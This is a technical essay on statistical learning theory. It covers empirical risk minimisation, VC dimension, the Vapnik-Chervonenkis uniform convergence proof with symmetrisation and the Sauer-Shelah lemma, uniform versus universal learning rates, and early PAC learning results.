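# Empirical risk minimisation: near-optimal worst-case rates for VC classes, and slow rates in universal learning

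## The learning problem and two ways to measure speed

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) is a principle for choosing a prediction rule from data. From a fixed set of candidate rules, it selects one that makes the fewest mistakes on the training examples. Logistic regression and most neural network training do the same, but with a smoother penalty in place of the mistake count. *A Researcher's Guide to Empirical Risk Minimization* (van der Laan, 2026) gives the general version, which selects any rule that minimises the average of a chosen loss function over the sample.

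The theory goes back to the 1971 uniform convergence theorem of the Soviet mathematicians Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. Its results are sharpest in the simplest case, where every example is labelled 0 or 1 and all mistakes count equally.

### Examples, rules and errors

A learning problem has a domain X, which is a set of objects such as e-mails or points on a line. An unknown probability distribution P generates pairs (x, y), where x is an object and y its label. The learner receives n such pairs, drawn independently, and outputs a rule h that assigns a label to every object in X. The true error of h, written er(h), is the probability that h mislabels a new pair drawn from P. The empirical error is the fraction of the n training pairs that h mislabels. The goal is a low true error, but the learner can compute only the empirical error because P is unknown.

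The rules from which the learner may choose form the concept class H. Analysts also use H to state assumptions about P. In the realizable case, H contains rules whose true error is zero or arbitrarily close to zero. The definition includes "arbitrarily close to zero" because P can be realizable even if every rule in H has positive error. For example, suppose the domain is the whole numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, and H consists of the threshold rules, which give label 1 to every number from some t upwards and 0 to the rest. Suppose also that P draws each number n with probability 2^(−n) and always labels it 0. The rule with threshold t then errs with probability 2^(−(t−1)), which is positive for every t but approaches zero as t grows, so P is realizable.

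In the agnostic case, P can be any distribution. *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning* (Hanneke and Moran, 2026) traces the term to a 1994 paper by Kearns, Schapire and Sellie. A small true error may be impossible for any learner, so success is measured by the excess risk, which is the learner's true error minus the lowest true error attainable within H. If random noise flips one label in ten, the best rule in H may have a true error of 0.10, and a learner that reaches 0.13 has an excess risk of 0.03.

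### ERM is a family of learners

Many rules can tie for the fewest mistakes on the training sample, so empirical risk minimisation (ERM) does not single out one learner. Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020) note in *A Theory of Universal Learning* that there are "many inequivalent ERM algorithms". In the realizable case, H contains rules with true error ε as small as one likes. A rule with true error ε mislabels at least one of n examples with probability at most nε, so with probability one some rule in H fits the whole sample. The members of H that agree with every training example seen so far form the version space, and an ERM learner is then any learner that picks its output from the version space.

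Two ERM learners can fit the same data and still have different error rates. For thresholds on the real line, suppose that the largest training point with label 0 is at 2.1 and the smallest with label 1 is at 3.4. Every threshold above 2.1 and up to 3.4 fits the data. One ERM learner chooses the midpoint, and another chooses the right end. If the correct threshold is 2.2, the second learner mislabels everything from 2.2 up to 3.4, so its error rate is the probability that P assigns to that interval. More data will usually shrink the gap between the largest point with label 0 and the smallest with label 1.

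For other classes, ERM can fail to learn. *Universal Rates of Empirical Risk Minimization* (Hanneke and Xu, 2024) gives an example on the interval from 0 to 1. H contains the rule that gives label 1 everywhere and, for every finite set of points, the rule that gives label 1 on that set and 0 elsewhere. Let P draw points uniformly and always attach the label 1. After n examples, the rule "always 1" and the rule that gives label 1 on exactly the points in the sample both have no training errors, so ERM may choose either. The true error of "always 1" is zero, but the true error of the other rule is one, however large n is.

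A theorem about ERM thus needs a convention on ties. Usually, the theorem must hold for every ERM learner, including the one that breaks ties in the most harmful way. This is called worst-case ERM. In the realizable case, Hanneke and Xu observe that no ERM learner can have a true error above the supremum of the true errors in the version space, and that for any given P some ERM learner comes arbitrarily close to that value. To prove an upper bound for ERM, one bounds the probability that some rule with true error above ε classifies all n examples correctly.

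Nobody would build such a learner on purpose, because breaking every tie in the worst way would require knowing P. An upper bound for worst-case ERM is strong because it covers every program that finds a rule with the fewest training errors, however it searches. A lower bound shows only that some way of breaking ties is slow, and a sensible way might be faster. Hanneke and Xu list the speed of "best-case" ERM as a problem for future work.

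In the agnostic case, the version space may be empty because no rule has to fit the sample perfectly. Hanneke and Xu (2025) follow the same convention in *Universal rates of ERM for agnostic learning*. They let the learner choose any rule with the fewest training errors and study the worst resulting excess risk.

### Shattering and the VC dimension

The class of finite sets was a problem because it could fit any labels on the sample and still predict anything elsewhere. The standard way to measure that flexibility is to count label patterns. A class H shatters a set of k points if its rules produce all 2^k patterns of 0s and 1s on those points. The VC dimension of H, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set that H shatters, or infinite if H shatters sets of every finite size. A VC class is a concept class with finite VC dimension.

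Thresholds on a line have VC dimension 1. A single point can receive either label, depending on which side of the threshold it falls, but for two points a < b, no threshold rule gives label 1 to a and label 0 to b.

The class of singletons on the whole numbers also has dimension 1. Each rule in this class gives label 1 to one number and 0 to all others. Any single number can therefore get either label, but no rule gives label 1 to two numbers.

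Let H contain, for every subset of an infinite set, the rule that labels points 1 in the subset and 0 outside it. This class produces every pattern on every finite set of points, so its VC dimension is infinite. The class of finite sets in the interval example also has infinite VC dimension, because any pattern on k points has only finitely many 1s. A finite class, by contrast, has VC dimension at most the base-2 logarithm of its size, because shattering k points takes at least 2^k different rules.

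Under a mild measurability condition, the 1971 theorem implies that every ERM learner succeeds on a class, with an error bound that holds for all distributions at once, if and only if the class has finite VC dimension (that is, it is a VC class).

### One bound for all distributions, or one for each

The requirement that a bound hold "for all distributions at once" matters more than it may seem. Schuurmans (1997), in *Characterizing Rational Versus Exponential Learning Curves*, defines the learning curve as the expected error of the learner's output as a function of the sample size. Each distribution P has its own curve. To compare curves, we fix a rate function R(n) that tends to zero, such as 1/n (called a linear rate in the literature) or e^(−n) (an exponential rate). A learner can then achieve the rate R on a class H in two senses, which we define here for the realizable case.

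A class is learnable at uniform rate R if there are a learner and constants C, c > 0 such that, for every realizable distribution P and every sample size n, the learner's expected error is at most C·R(cn).

A class is learnable at universal rate R if there is a learner with the following property. For every realizable distribution P, there are constants C, c > 0, which may depend on P, such that the learner's expected error after n training examples is at most C·R(cn) for every n.

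The two statements differ only in that the uniform one requires the same constants C and c for every P, while the universal one lets them depend on P. The uniform version belongs to classical probably approximately correct (PAC) learning theory, and Bousquet and colleagues built the general theory of the universal one. The constant c inside R makes no real difference to a linear rate, since C/(cn) is still a constant divided by n. It does matter for an exponential rate, because e^(−cn) falls very slowly at first when c is tiny, yet still counts as exponential under the definition.

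Intermediate orders exist too. Brukhim, Hanneke and colleagues (2026), in *Marginal-Nonuniform Multiclass Learning*, study constants that may depend on how the objects are distributed but not on the correct labelling. Their motivating examples include a hospital that collects radiology images before anyone has decided what to detect in them.

A very small example shows how far apart the uniform and universal readings can be. Let the domain have two points, a and b, and let H have two rules: "always 0", and "1 at a, 0 at b". Suppose P draws a with probability p, always with label 1, and otherwise draws b with label 0. Consider the ERM learner that outputs "always 0" until an example of a forces it to switch. It errs only if a is missing from all n examples, which happens with probability (1−p)^n, and its true error is then p. Its learning curve is

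p(1−p)^n.

For every p this is at most p·e^(−pn), an exponential rate with C = p and c = p. No single c works for all p, because p can be arbitrarily close to zero. For a given n, setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives the worst case, p = 1/(n+1), where the curve has the value (1/(n+1))·(n/(n+1))^n. The second factor falls from 1/2 at n = 1 towards 1/e, about 0.37, so the upper envelope of these curves behaves like 1/(en) for large n.

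| Expected error | n = 10 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.1 | 0.035 | 0.0000027 | below 10^(−46) |
| p = 0.01 | 0.0090 | 0.0037 | 0.00000043 |
| p = 0.001 | 0.00099 | 0.00090 | 0.00037 |
| largest over all p | 0.035 | 0.0037 | 0.00037 |

In each row with a fixed p, the values eventually drop rapidly toward zero. The values in the bottom row shrink only by a factor of about ten for each tenfold increase in data, because the p that gives the maximum changes with n and is roughly 1/n.

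No other learner can avoid this problem. If a has not appeared in the sample, a deterministic learner must guess its label, and the guess is wrong for one of the two possible labels. The best uniform rate for this two-rule class is therefore linear, while its universal rate is exponential.

In this example, one learner produces all the curves and also has the best possible envelope, which is partly luck. In *Reconciling Universal and Uniform Learning with Q-Aggregation*, Høgsgaard, Rebeschini and Wegel (2026) study regression with squared loss and warn that the best worst-case curve and the best individual curves may belong to different algorithms. If they do, the familiar picture of an envelope resting on a bundle of exponential curves combines curves from two learners.

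Bousquet and colleagues argue that the universal measure is closer to practice. A data source usually stays fixed while the sample grows, so an engineer who plots test error against sample size sees one curve. To observe the uniform rate, the engineer would have to repeat the experiment on many distributions and keep only the worst result at each n. This seems right as a description of learning curves, but the uniform bound is more useful for planning. In the two-point example, it guarantees an expected error below 0.001 with 368 examples, whatever p is. The universal guarantee is only that suitable constants C and c exist for each p, and that alone isn't enough to work out how many examples are sufficient.

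### What it means to be learnable at a rate

Bousquet and colleagues call a class H learnable at rate R if some learner satisfies the universal statement above. For lower bounds, they call H not learnable at a rate faster than R if, for every learner, there are a realizable P and constants C, c > 0 such that the expected error is at least C·R(cn) for infinitely many n. Infinitely many n are enough because an upper bound must hold for every n. If the expected error keeps returning to R, no essentially faster rate can bound it, even if it falls far below R for long stretches.

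The harder requirement is that a single distribution must do all of this. *On the Learning Curves of Revenue Maximization* (2026), which applies the same framework to a seller's revenue, calls this a key difference between the two theories. A uniform lower bound may use a new distribution for each n, as the choice p = 1/(n+1) did. That choice doesn't establish a slow universal rate, because the learning curve for each fixed p decays exponentially. To force a slow universal rate, a single P must contain difficulties at infinitely many scales, so that some remain unresolved at every n. One example is the distribution that draws the number t with probability 2^(−t).

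The definitions change slightly for ERM, to fit the worst-case convention. In Hanneke and Xu's version, ERM learns H at rate R if, for every realizable P, there are constants for which the bound holds for every ERM learner. The rate is no faster than R if, for some realizable P, some ERM learner has expected error at least C·R(cn) for infinitely many n. When both hold, R is the exact rate of ERM on H. The agnostic definitions are the same, with excess risk in place of error and all distributions in place of realizable ones.

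Finally, a class requires arbitrarily slow rates if, for every function R that tends to zero, however slowly, it is not learnable faster than R. This is not the same as failure to learn. Take all subsets of the whole numbers, and let P draw the number x with probability p(x) and a fixed label. The worst ERM learner mislabels exactly the numbers missing from its sample, so its expected error is the sum over all x of

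p(x)(1−p(x))^n.

These are the curves from the two-point example, now added within one distribution. Each term falls exponentially and the sum tends to zero for every P, but the tail of small probabilities can make the sum converge arbitrarily slowly. Bousquet and colleagues show that no other learner has a guaranteed rate on this class either. The uniform result is even worse. If P spreads its probability evenly over 100n numbers, a sample of size n leaves at least 99 per cent of them unseen, so worst-case ERM has error at least 0.99 at that n.

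A uniform rate is also a universal rate, with constants that do not depend on P. Every ERM learner has a uniform rate on a VC class, so ERM can be arbitrarily slow only on classes of infinite VC dimension.

How fast does the error of worst-case ERM fall on a given class H when one bound must hold for every distribution, and how fast does it fall when the distribution stays fixed as the sample grows? If another learner is faster on the same class, which property of H makes ERM slower?

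## 1971: the uniform convergence theorem and its proof

Take a single rule h that someone chose before seeing any data. The law of large numbers guarantees that its empirical error approaches its true error as the sample grows, and Hoeffding's inequality gives a speed. Write S for the sample of n training pairs and er(h, S) for the empirical error of h on it. For every distribution and every ε > 0, the probability that er(h, S) and er(h) differ by more than ε is at most

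2e^(−2nε²).

With ε = 0.1 and 185 examples, this is just under 5 per cent.

ERM chooses a rule for its low error on S, so the inequality does not apply to its output. Suppose the labels are fair coin flips, so that every rule has a true error of 1/2, and let H consist of 1,000 rules whose predictions are also set by coin flips. A given rule fits ten distinct examples perfectly with probability 1/1,024, but the probability that at least one of the 1,000 does so is about 62 per cent. When that happens, ERM outputs a rule with no training errors and a true error of 1/2.

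This point was contested in Moscow in the 1960s, when Vapnik and Chervonenkis worked on pattern recognition at the Institute of Control Sciences. Gammerman and Vovk (2015) recount in *Alexey Chervonenkis's Bibliography* that distinguished colleagues saw no need for a correction, because they thought a bound that holds for every rule must hold for the one the algorithm picks. In the summer of 1965, Chervonenkis answered one of them, Yakov Khurgin, by comparing the search for the best rule to a trip to a venereal clinic. The chance that a random person in Moscow has syphilis is tiny, but it is much larger for a person in the clinic, even though the clinic is also in Moscow.

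The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities (the union bound). So for a finite class of N rules, the probability that any rule's empirical error differs from its true error by more than ε is at most 2N·e^(−2nε²). This bound is useless for infinite classes, which include most interesting classes, even the thresholds on a line. The 1971 theorem replaces N with a number that stays finite for infinite classes.

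### At most twice the largest gap

Call |er(h, S) − er(h)| the gap of the rule h. If every gap in H is small at the same time, ERM must do well, and the proof takes three lines. Let ε be a bound on all the gaps, let g be the output of ERM, and let h be any other rule in H. Then

er(g) ≤ er(g, S) + ε

er(g, S) + ε ≤ er(h, S) + ε

er(h, S) + ε ≤ er(h) + 2ε.

The first and third lines use the bound on the gaps. The second holds because no rule in H makes fewer training errors than g. Since h was arbitrary, the true error of g exceeds the infimum of the true errors in H by at most 2ε, even if no rule in H attains that infimum. The argument does not depend on how ERM breaks ties, so it covers worst-case ERM.

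In the third line, h can be one fixed rule that is close to the best, so Hoeffding's inequality is enough to control its gap. Only the first line needs control over the whole class, and only to ensure that no rule looks much better on the sample than it really is. Rules that look worse than they are do no comparable harm, as an example from Hanneke and Xu shows. It uses the earlier class of finite sets on the interval from 0 to 1, but without the rule "always 1", and a distribution P that draws points uniformly and labels them all 0. The rule that gives label 1 on exactly the sampled points has an empirical error of one and a true error of zero, so the largest gap is one at every sample size. But every rule in H has true error zero, so ERM always returns a rule with true error zero.

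Small gaps are therefore sufficient for ERM to succeed under a given distribution, but not necessary. Vapnik and Chervonenkis later worked out when one-sided convergence holds, which is the only direction ERM needs. Gammerman and Vovk describe this one-sided convergence as equivalent to the consistency of ERM. The two-sided version remains the standard starting point because it is simpler, and because the difference disappears when the guarantee must hold for all distributions. Modern proofs keep the same two steps, which van der Laan presents as a deterministic inequality like the one above, followed by a probabilistic bound on the gaps.

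### The theorem

The growth function of H, written Π(n), replaces N. It is the largest number of different label patterns that the rules in H produce on any n points. Thresholds on a line give Π(n) = n + 1, because only the position of the threshold among the n points matters. The VC dimension is the largest n for which Π(n) = 2^n.

The theorem holds for every class H (subject to a measurability condition discussed below), every distribution P, every sample size n and every ε between 0 and 1. The probability that some rule in H has a gap larger than ε is at most

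4·Π(2n)·e^(−nε²/8).

Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved this bound for n ≥ 2/ε² in *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities* (1971). The standard textbook *Neural Network Learning* (Anthony and Bartlett, 2009) states it with the same constants but without the condition, since for smaller n the bound is above 1 and so holds trivially.

As its title suggests, the 1971 paper is about events, their frequencies in a sample and their probabilities, rather than rules and labels. To apply it to learning, we assign to each rule h the event "h mislabels the pair (x, y)". The frequency of this event is the empirical error of h, and its probability is the true error. Once the labels in a sample are fixed, a rule's mistakes determine the labels it predicts and vice versa. The error events therefore produce no more patterns than the rules do, so their growth function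 is no larger.

The exponential factor shrinks by a constant ratio with each new example, so the bound tends to zero if Π(2n) grows like a power of n. If H has infinite VC dimension, however, Π(2n) equals 4^n and the bound is never below 1.

### The ghost sample

The theorem is difficult to prove because er(h) depends on how h labels the entire domain. Infinitely many rules can agree on every point of S and still have different gaps, so counting label patterns on S doesn't help while er(h) is in the formula.

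The way around this is to estimate er(h) from a second sample T, made up of n fresh pairs from P. Nobody collects T. It exists only inside the proof, and for that reason the literature calls it a ghost sample. Call S bad if some rule has a gap larger than ε, and call the pair (S, T) split if some rule has error rates on S and T that differ by at least ε/2. The first claim is that, for n ≥ 2/ε²,

Pr(S is bad) ≤ 2·Pr((S, T) is split).

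To see this, suppose S is bad and pick a rule h whose gap on S exceeds ε. Since h depends only on S, and T is independent of S, we can treat h as fixed when T is drawn. Its error rate on T, er(h, T), has mean er(h) and variance at most 1/(4n). By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability that er(h, T) differs from er(h) by more than ε/2 is at most 1/(nε²), which is at most 1/2. So with probability at least 1/2, er(h, T) is within ε/2 of er(h). Since er(h, S) is more than ε away from er(h), the two error rates then differ by more than ε/2, and the pair is split. The probability of a split pair is therefore at least half the probability of a bad S.

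This step, called symmetrisation, introduces a factor of 2 into the bound and replaces ε with ε/2. It is useful because whether (S, T) is split depends only on how the rules label 2n points.

### Swapping and counting

We pair the i-th example of S with the i-th example of T. For each pair, we flip a fair coin and swap the two examples if it lands heads. All 2n examples are independent draws from P, so the swaps do not change the distribution of the pair (S, T) or the probability that it is split. It is therefore enough to fix an arbitrary list of 2n examples and bound the probability that the coin flips produce a split. This probability does not depend on P, which is why the theorem holds for every P.

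With the 2n examples held fixed, two rules that give them the same labels have the same error rates on S and on T after any swaps. So we need to consider only one rule for each label pattern, and there are at most Π(2n) patterns. By the union bound, the probability of a split is at most Π(2n) times the largest probability of a split for any one of these rules.

For a single rule, let a be 1 at each position where the rule errs only on the T side, −1 where it errs only on the S side, and 0 where it errs on both or neither. A swap changes the sign of a, so the difference between the two error rates is the average of n numbers, each at most 1 in size, whose signs are set by independent coin flips. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that this average is at least ε/2 in size is at most 2e^(−nε²/8). Multiplying by the number of patterns and by the 2 from the ghost sample gives 4·Π(2n)·e^(−nε²/8),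 which proves the theorem.

As an extreme case, suppose a rule makes no mistakes on S and 20 on T. All 20 coins at those positions had to fall the right way, which has probability 2^(−20), or about one in a million. The shuffle therefore rarely makes a given rule look perfect on one half and poor on the other, and there are only Π(2n) chances for this to happen.

The original proof has the same outline but uses more rearrangements of the double sample. Vapnik and Chervonenkis average over all (2n)! orderings, which gives a sum of binomial coefficients for each event. They bound that sum by 2e^(−nε²/8) and omit the derivation, calling it "simple but long". Anthony and Bartlett credit later authors, including David Pollard in 1984, with noticing that pairwise swaps make the proof easier.

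### The Sauer-Shelah lemma

It remains to bound Π(2n). A class of VC dimension d cannot produce all 2^n patterns on n points once n is larger than d, but the definition alone does not rule out that it produces nearly all of them. The Sauer-Shelah lemma does. For n ≥ d ≥ 1, it states that Π(n) is at most the number of subsets of n points with d or fewer elements:

Π(n) ≤ C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d) ≤ (en/d)^d,

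where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i points out of n. For d = 10 and n = 100, the sum is about 1.9 × 10^13, out of roughly 1.3 × 10^30 conceivable patterns. There is no middle ground between a polynomial number of patterns and all of them.

Anthony and Bartlett give a short proof that goes back to J. Michael Steele in 1978. They write the patterns that H produces on the n points as the rows of a table of 0s and 1s, with one column per point. They then go through the columns, changing each 1 to a 0 unless the resulting row is already in the table, and repeat this until nothing changes. The process must stop because each change reduces the number of 1s, and the number of rows stays the same because no change creates a duplicate.

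The changes also create no new shattered sets. Suppose the table shatters a set R of columns after a change to column x. If x is not in R, the change did not affect the columns in R, so the old table shattered R too. If x is in R, then for every pattern on the rest of R, the new table has a row with that pattern and a 1 in column x. The change left that 1 in place only because the same row with a 0 in column x was already in the table. The old table had both rows for every pattern, so it also shattered R.

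Let r be any row of the final table, and let A be the set of columns in which r has a 1. Since no more changes are possible, turning any of these 1s into 0s gives another row of the table. The table therefore shatters A, so A has at most d elements. Every row thus has at most d ones, and the number of possible rows with at most d ones is the sum in the lemma.

To prove the second inequality, we multiply the sum by (d/n)^d. Since d/n is at most 1, each term C(n, i)·(d/n)^d is at most C(n, i)·(d/n)^i. By the binomial theorem, these add up to at most (1 + d/n)^n, which is at most e^d.

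Several people found the lemma independently, for unrelated reasons. Vapnik and Chervonenkis announced it in 1968 without a proof and submitted the full paper in May 1969. Their version had an exponent of d + 1 instead of d. Norbert Sauer's 1972 paper has the best possible bound, which the class of all d-element subsets of an infinite set attains. Saharon Shelah also published the result in 1972, as part of his work in mathematical logic. For *On the Vapnik-Chevonenkis-Sauer lemma*, Bottou went through the dates and wrote to Sauer, who remembered that Paul Erdős had brought him the question on a visit to Calgary. Bottou suggests that Erdős may have got it from the 1968 announcement. Sauer had also heard that Shelah once asked Micha Perles to prove such a lemma, that Perles did, and that both men had forgotten about it by the time Shelah asked Perles again.

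### How many examples the bound requires

Combining the theorem with the lemma at 2n points gives a guarantee for ERM on any class of VC dimension d. The probability of a gap larger than ε is at most 4(2en/d)^d·e^(−nε²/8), and the excess risk is at most 2ε when there is no such gap. Solving for ε shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the excess risk of every ERM learner is at most the square root of

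(32/n)·(d·ln(2en/d) + ln(4/δ)).

Take d = 10, which is the VC dimension of linear classifiers with nine inputs. To get an excess risk of at most 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence, all gaps must be at most 0.05, and n has to satisfy

4(2en/10)^10·e^(−n·0.05²/8) ≤ 0.05.

The smallest such n is about 408,000. About 90,000 examples are enough if the aim is only to estimate every rule's error to within 0.1. Anthony and Bartlett also derive a formula that gives n directly, (64/ε²)(2d·ln(12/ε) + ln(4/δ)), where ε is now the excess risk. This formula is slightly looser and gives about 641,000.

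A finite class of 1,024 rules also has VC dimension at most 10, but for it Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound give the same guarantee with only 2,125 examples. The theorem requires 192 times as many, for two reasons. The use of a ghost sample in the proof weakens the exponent from 2nε² to nε²/8, which accounts for a factor of 16. The other factor of 12 comes from the logarithm of the number of patterns, which is about 123 at the theorem's sample size, whereas the logarithm of 1,024 is 6.9.

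Bottou concludes that the original bounds are not usable in practical machine learning, and that sharper versions of the lemma do little to change this. Practical use requires bounds that take the actual data and algorithm into account. This criticism seems fair as far as the constants go, but the theorem does show how the number of examples that is enough grows, roughly in proportion to d and to 1/ε², regardless of the distribution, the number of inputs or the number of rules in H.

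The theorem also implies a first set of learning rates. For d = 10 and 95 per cent confidence, the bound on the excess risk is 0.54 at 10,000 examples, 0.19 at 100,000 and 0.066 at a million. Each tenfold increase in data divides the bound by a little under 3, whereas a rate of 1/√n would divide it by 3.16. The difference is due to the logarithm in the formula. Every ERM learner on a VC class thus has a uniform rate of √(log(n)/n) in the agnostic case. In the realizable case, a variant of the proof that counts coin flips, as in the one-in-a-million example, gives a faster rate of log(n)/n.

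### When the VC dimension is infinite

Distribution-free uniform convergence fails for every class H of infinite VC dimension. A bound above 1 does not prove this, since the bound could be loose, but the earlier argument about subsets of the whole numbers carries over. For any sample size n, H shatters some set of 100n points. Suppose P draws uniformly from these points and labels them all 0. Whatever the sample, some rule in H fits it perfectly and errs on every unseen point, so its true error is at least 0.99. The probability of a gap larger than ε is therefore one for every ε below 0.99. A large enough shattered set brings the gap as close to one as desired.

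The gap also harms ERM, which may output exactly that rule. Using a different learner would not avoid the problem. If fair coin flips label the 100n points, any guess about an unseen point is right half the time. Any learner's expected error is therefore at least 0.495 on average over the labellings, and so at least 0.495 for some labelling. Hanneke and Moran credit Vapnik and Chervonenkis's 1974 book with the resulting equivalence, that some learner has an excess risk tending to zero uniformly over all distributions if and only if the VC dimension is finite, in which case ERM is such a learner.

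The construction uses a new distribution for each n. For a fixed P, Vapnik and Chervonenkis found a necessary and sufficient condition based on the number of patterns on a random sample of n points from P, rather than the largest number on any n points. They call the expected base-2 logarithm of this number the entropy, H(n). The gaps converge to zero uniformly under P if and only if H(n)/n tends to zero.

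An example in the 1971 paper, a class of infinite VC dimension, shows how the condition works. The events are all open subsets of the interval from 0 to 1. Under the uniform distribution the sampled points are all different, and open sets pick out every subset of them, so H(n) = n. Convergence fails because the union of tiny open intervals around the sampled points has frequency one but probability near zero.

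The second class consists of all subsets of the whole numbers. It produces 2^k patterns on a sample with k distinct values, so the entropy is the expected number of distinct values. For any P, this number grows more slowly than n, because a finite set of values has almost all the probability and the sample keeps repeating them. The gaps therefore tend to zero for every P, but no single rate holds for all P.

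Gammerman and Vovk describe a later result about how uniform convergence fails. Michel Talagrand found it first, and Chervonenkis made it quantitative. If H(n)/n tends to a number c > 0, there is a set of probability c on which the class shatters almost every finite sample. The failure therefore comes from a region where the class can fit any labels, rather than from small errors spread over the domain.

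### The Glivenko-Cantelli theorem

The oldest uniform convergence result, the Glivenko-Cantelli theorem of 1933, concerns a single class of events, the rays on a line. Let F(a) be the probability that a random number is below a, and let Fₙ(a) be the fraction of n sampled values below a. By the theorem, the largest difference between Fₙ(a) and F(a) over all a tends to zero with probability one as n grows. Each ray is the event "the value is below a" for some a.

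Vapnik and Chervonenkis recover the Glivenko–Cantelli theorem as an example. Rays have the growth function n + 1, so the probability of a gap larger than ε is at most 4(2n + 1)·e^(−nε²/8). These bounds have a finite sum over n, so by the Borel–Cantelli lemma, with probability one, the largest gap exceeds ε only finitely often. The same argument works for every VC class.

A class is now called Glivenko-Cantelli for P if the largest gap tends to zero under P, and uniform Glivenko-Cantelli if it does so at a rate that does not depend on P. The uniform convergence theorem and the construction with 100n points together show that the uniform Glivenko-Cantelli classes are exactly the VC classes. The class of all subsets of the whole numbers has only the weaker, universal property, which is that the gap tends to zero under each P, possibly at a different rate for each.

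### The measurability condition

The theorem speaks of the probability that some rule in H has a large gap. If H is uncountable, this event is an uncountable union of events, and such a union need not have a probability at all. The introduction of the 1971 paper assumes that the largest gap between frequency and probability is measurable. Gammerman and Vovk pass on a correction by the probabilist Richard Dudley: this is not sufficient, and the proof needs the largest difference between the two half-samples to be measurable. (The 1971 paper does assume this as well, a few pages later.)

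Authors today usually state a condition on H that guarantees the measurability the proof needs. Hanneke and Moran assume that the domain is a well-behaved (Polish) space and that the rules in H are indexed by a parameter from another such space, with the label a Borel-measurable function of the parameter and the point together. This covers practically every class that anyone uses. *Null Measurability at the Symmetrization Interface in VC Learning* (Gupta, 2026) examines what the ghost-sample step needs in the realizable case. Under this kind of condition, the event that some rule does much worse on T than on S need not be a Borel set, but it differs from one only by part of a set of probability zero, so it still has a probability and the proof remains valid. The counterexample to the Borel property is a class of singletons with VC dimension 1, so the problem can arise even when the VC dimension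 is small. Gupta formalised the main results in the proof-checking language Lean 4.

### From frequencies of events to learning

The 1971 paper is written as pure probability theory, but Vapnik and Chervonenkis had learning in mind from the start. *Measures of Complexity* (Vovk, Papadopoulos and Gammerman, 2015) describes how their work led to it. By 1964 they had a bound for algorithms that choose from a finite set of rules and make no errors on the training data. Critics objected that this was a very special case. In July 1966, the growth function removed the restriction to finite sets. Allowing for training errors then led to the general question of when frequencies converge to probabilities over a whole class of events.

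Vapnik and Chervonenkis submitted a three-page note announcing the result in 1966 and hoped that Andrei Kolmogorov would present it to the Academy of Sciences. According to Gammerman and Vovk, it went instead to Boris Gnedenko, who told them that their work was not statistics. The director of their institute eventually presented it, and the journal moved it from the "Probability theory" section to "Cybernetics". *In hindsight* (Bottou, 2013) describes the note as more revealing than the full paper because it had room only for the essentials. In its introduction, Vapnik and Chervonenkis write that a uniform law of large numbers "is necessary in the construction of learning algorithms".

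A companion paper of 1971 explained how the theorem applies to learning, and the 1974 book *Theory of Pattern Recognition* developed this into a general theory. In Bottou's account, the main gain was to divide the problem cleanly into three parts: how well the best rule in H can do, how close the learner comes to that rule with a limited sample, and how hard the computation is. The theorem deals with the second part, which conflicts with the first because a larger class may contain a better rule but has more label patterns and hence a weaker guarantee. The book proposes structural risk minimisation, which arranges classes in order of increasing VC dimension and chooses among them by weighing training error against the size of the bound. An appendix to the same chapter gives lower bounds, in terms of the VC dimension, on what any learning algorithm can guarantee.

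## 1974 to 1994: the sense in which ERM is optimal

In 1984 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed a model of learning that became known as probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. An unknown distribution generates the examples, an unknown target rule from H labels them, and the learner has to find a good approximation of the target in a feasible amount of time. For any ε and δ above zero, the learner's output must have a true error of at most ε ("approximately correct") with probability at least 1 − δ ("probably"). The number of examples may depend on ε and δ, but not on the distribution or the target.

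Vapnik and Chervonenkis had already treated the statistical side of this problem in their 1974 book. In 1989, Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, in *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*, brought the two lines of work together. They set computing time aside and proved that, apart from trivial classes and under a measurability condition, the following statements are equivalent:

- H has finite VC dimension.
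- Some learner meets the PAC requirement on H.
- Every ERM learner meets the PAC requirement on H.

If the VC dimension is d, every ERM learner succeeds once n is at least (4/ε)·log₂(2/δ) and at least (8d/ε)·log₂(13/ε).

Their introductory example is the concept of a man of "medium build", defined as a weight between 150 and 185 pounds and a height between 5'4" and 6'0", which is a rectangle in the plane. One ERM learner outputs the smallest rectangle around the positive examples. This rectangle lies inside the true one, so the learner errs only in the margin between them. If the true rectangle has probability below ε, so does the margin. Otherwise, we can mark a strip along the inside of each side of the true rectangle, just wide enough to have probability ε/4. If every strip contains an example, the margin lies within the four strips and the error is at most ε. A given strip contains none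 of the n examples with probability at most (1 − ε/4)^n, so the error exceeds ε with probability at most 4e^(−εn/4). For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, 176 examples are enough, however height and weight are distributed.

This argument depends on the shape of rectangles and on one particular way of breaking ties. The general theorem needs neither.

### Why a perfect fit gives 1/n

Suppose first that H has N rules. A rule with true error above ε classifies all n examples correctly with probability at most (1 − ε)^n, which is at most e^(−εn). By the union bound, the probability that any such rule classifies them all correctly is at most N·e^(−εn), which is at most δ when n is at least (1/ε)·ln(N/δ). With 1,024 rules, 100 examples guarantee a true error of at most 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence. In the agnostic case, Hoeffding's inequality required 2,125 examples for an excess risk of 0.1.

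The exponent now contains ε where Hoeffding's inequality has ε², because a rule with a small true error makes few mistakes and their number varies little. A rule with true error ε makes εn mistakes on average in n examples, with a standard deviation of about √(εn). To make no mistakes, it must fall about √(εn) standard deviations below its average, which is already unlikely when εn is 10. A rule with an error much larger than 1/n is therefore very likely to make a mistake in the sample. Telling a rule with error 0.50 from one with error 0.50 − ε is harder, because both mistake counts have a standard deviation of about √n/2. Their averages differ by εn, which is large compared with that standard deviation only when ε is well above 1/√n.

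For infinite classes, Blumer and colleagues adapt the ghost-sample proof. Suppose some rule in H fits the sample S perfectly but has true error above ε. On the ghost sample T, it makes more than εn mistakes on average, and for n ≥ 2/ε it makes at least εn/2 mistakes with probability at least one half. So the probability that such a rule exists is at most twice the probability that some rule in H makes no mistakes on S and at least εn/2 on T.

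Now fix the 2n examples and swap pairs at random, as before. If a rule makes k mistakes in total, all k land in T with probability at most 2^(−k). Since k is at least εn/2 and the rules produce at most Π(2n) patterns, the probability that the version space contains a rule with true error above ε is at most

2·Π(2n)·2^(−εn/2) ≤ 2(2en/d)^d·2^(−εn/2).

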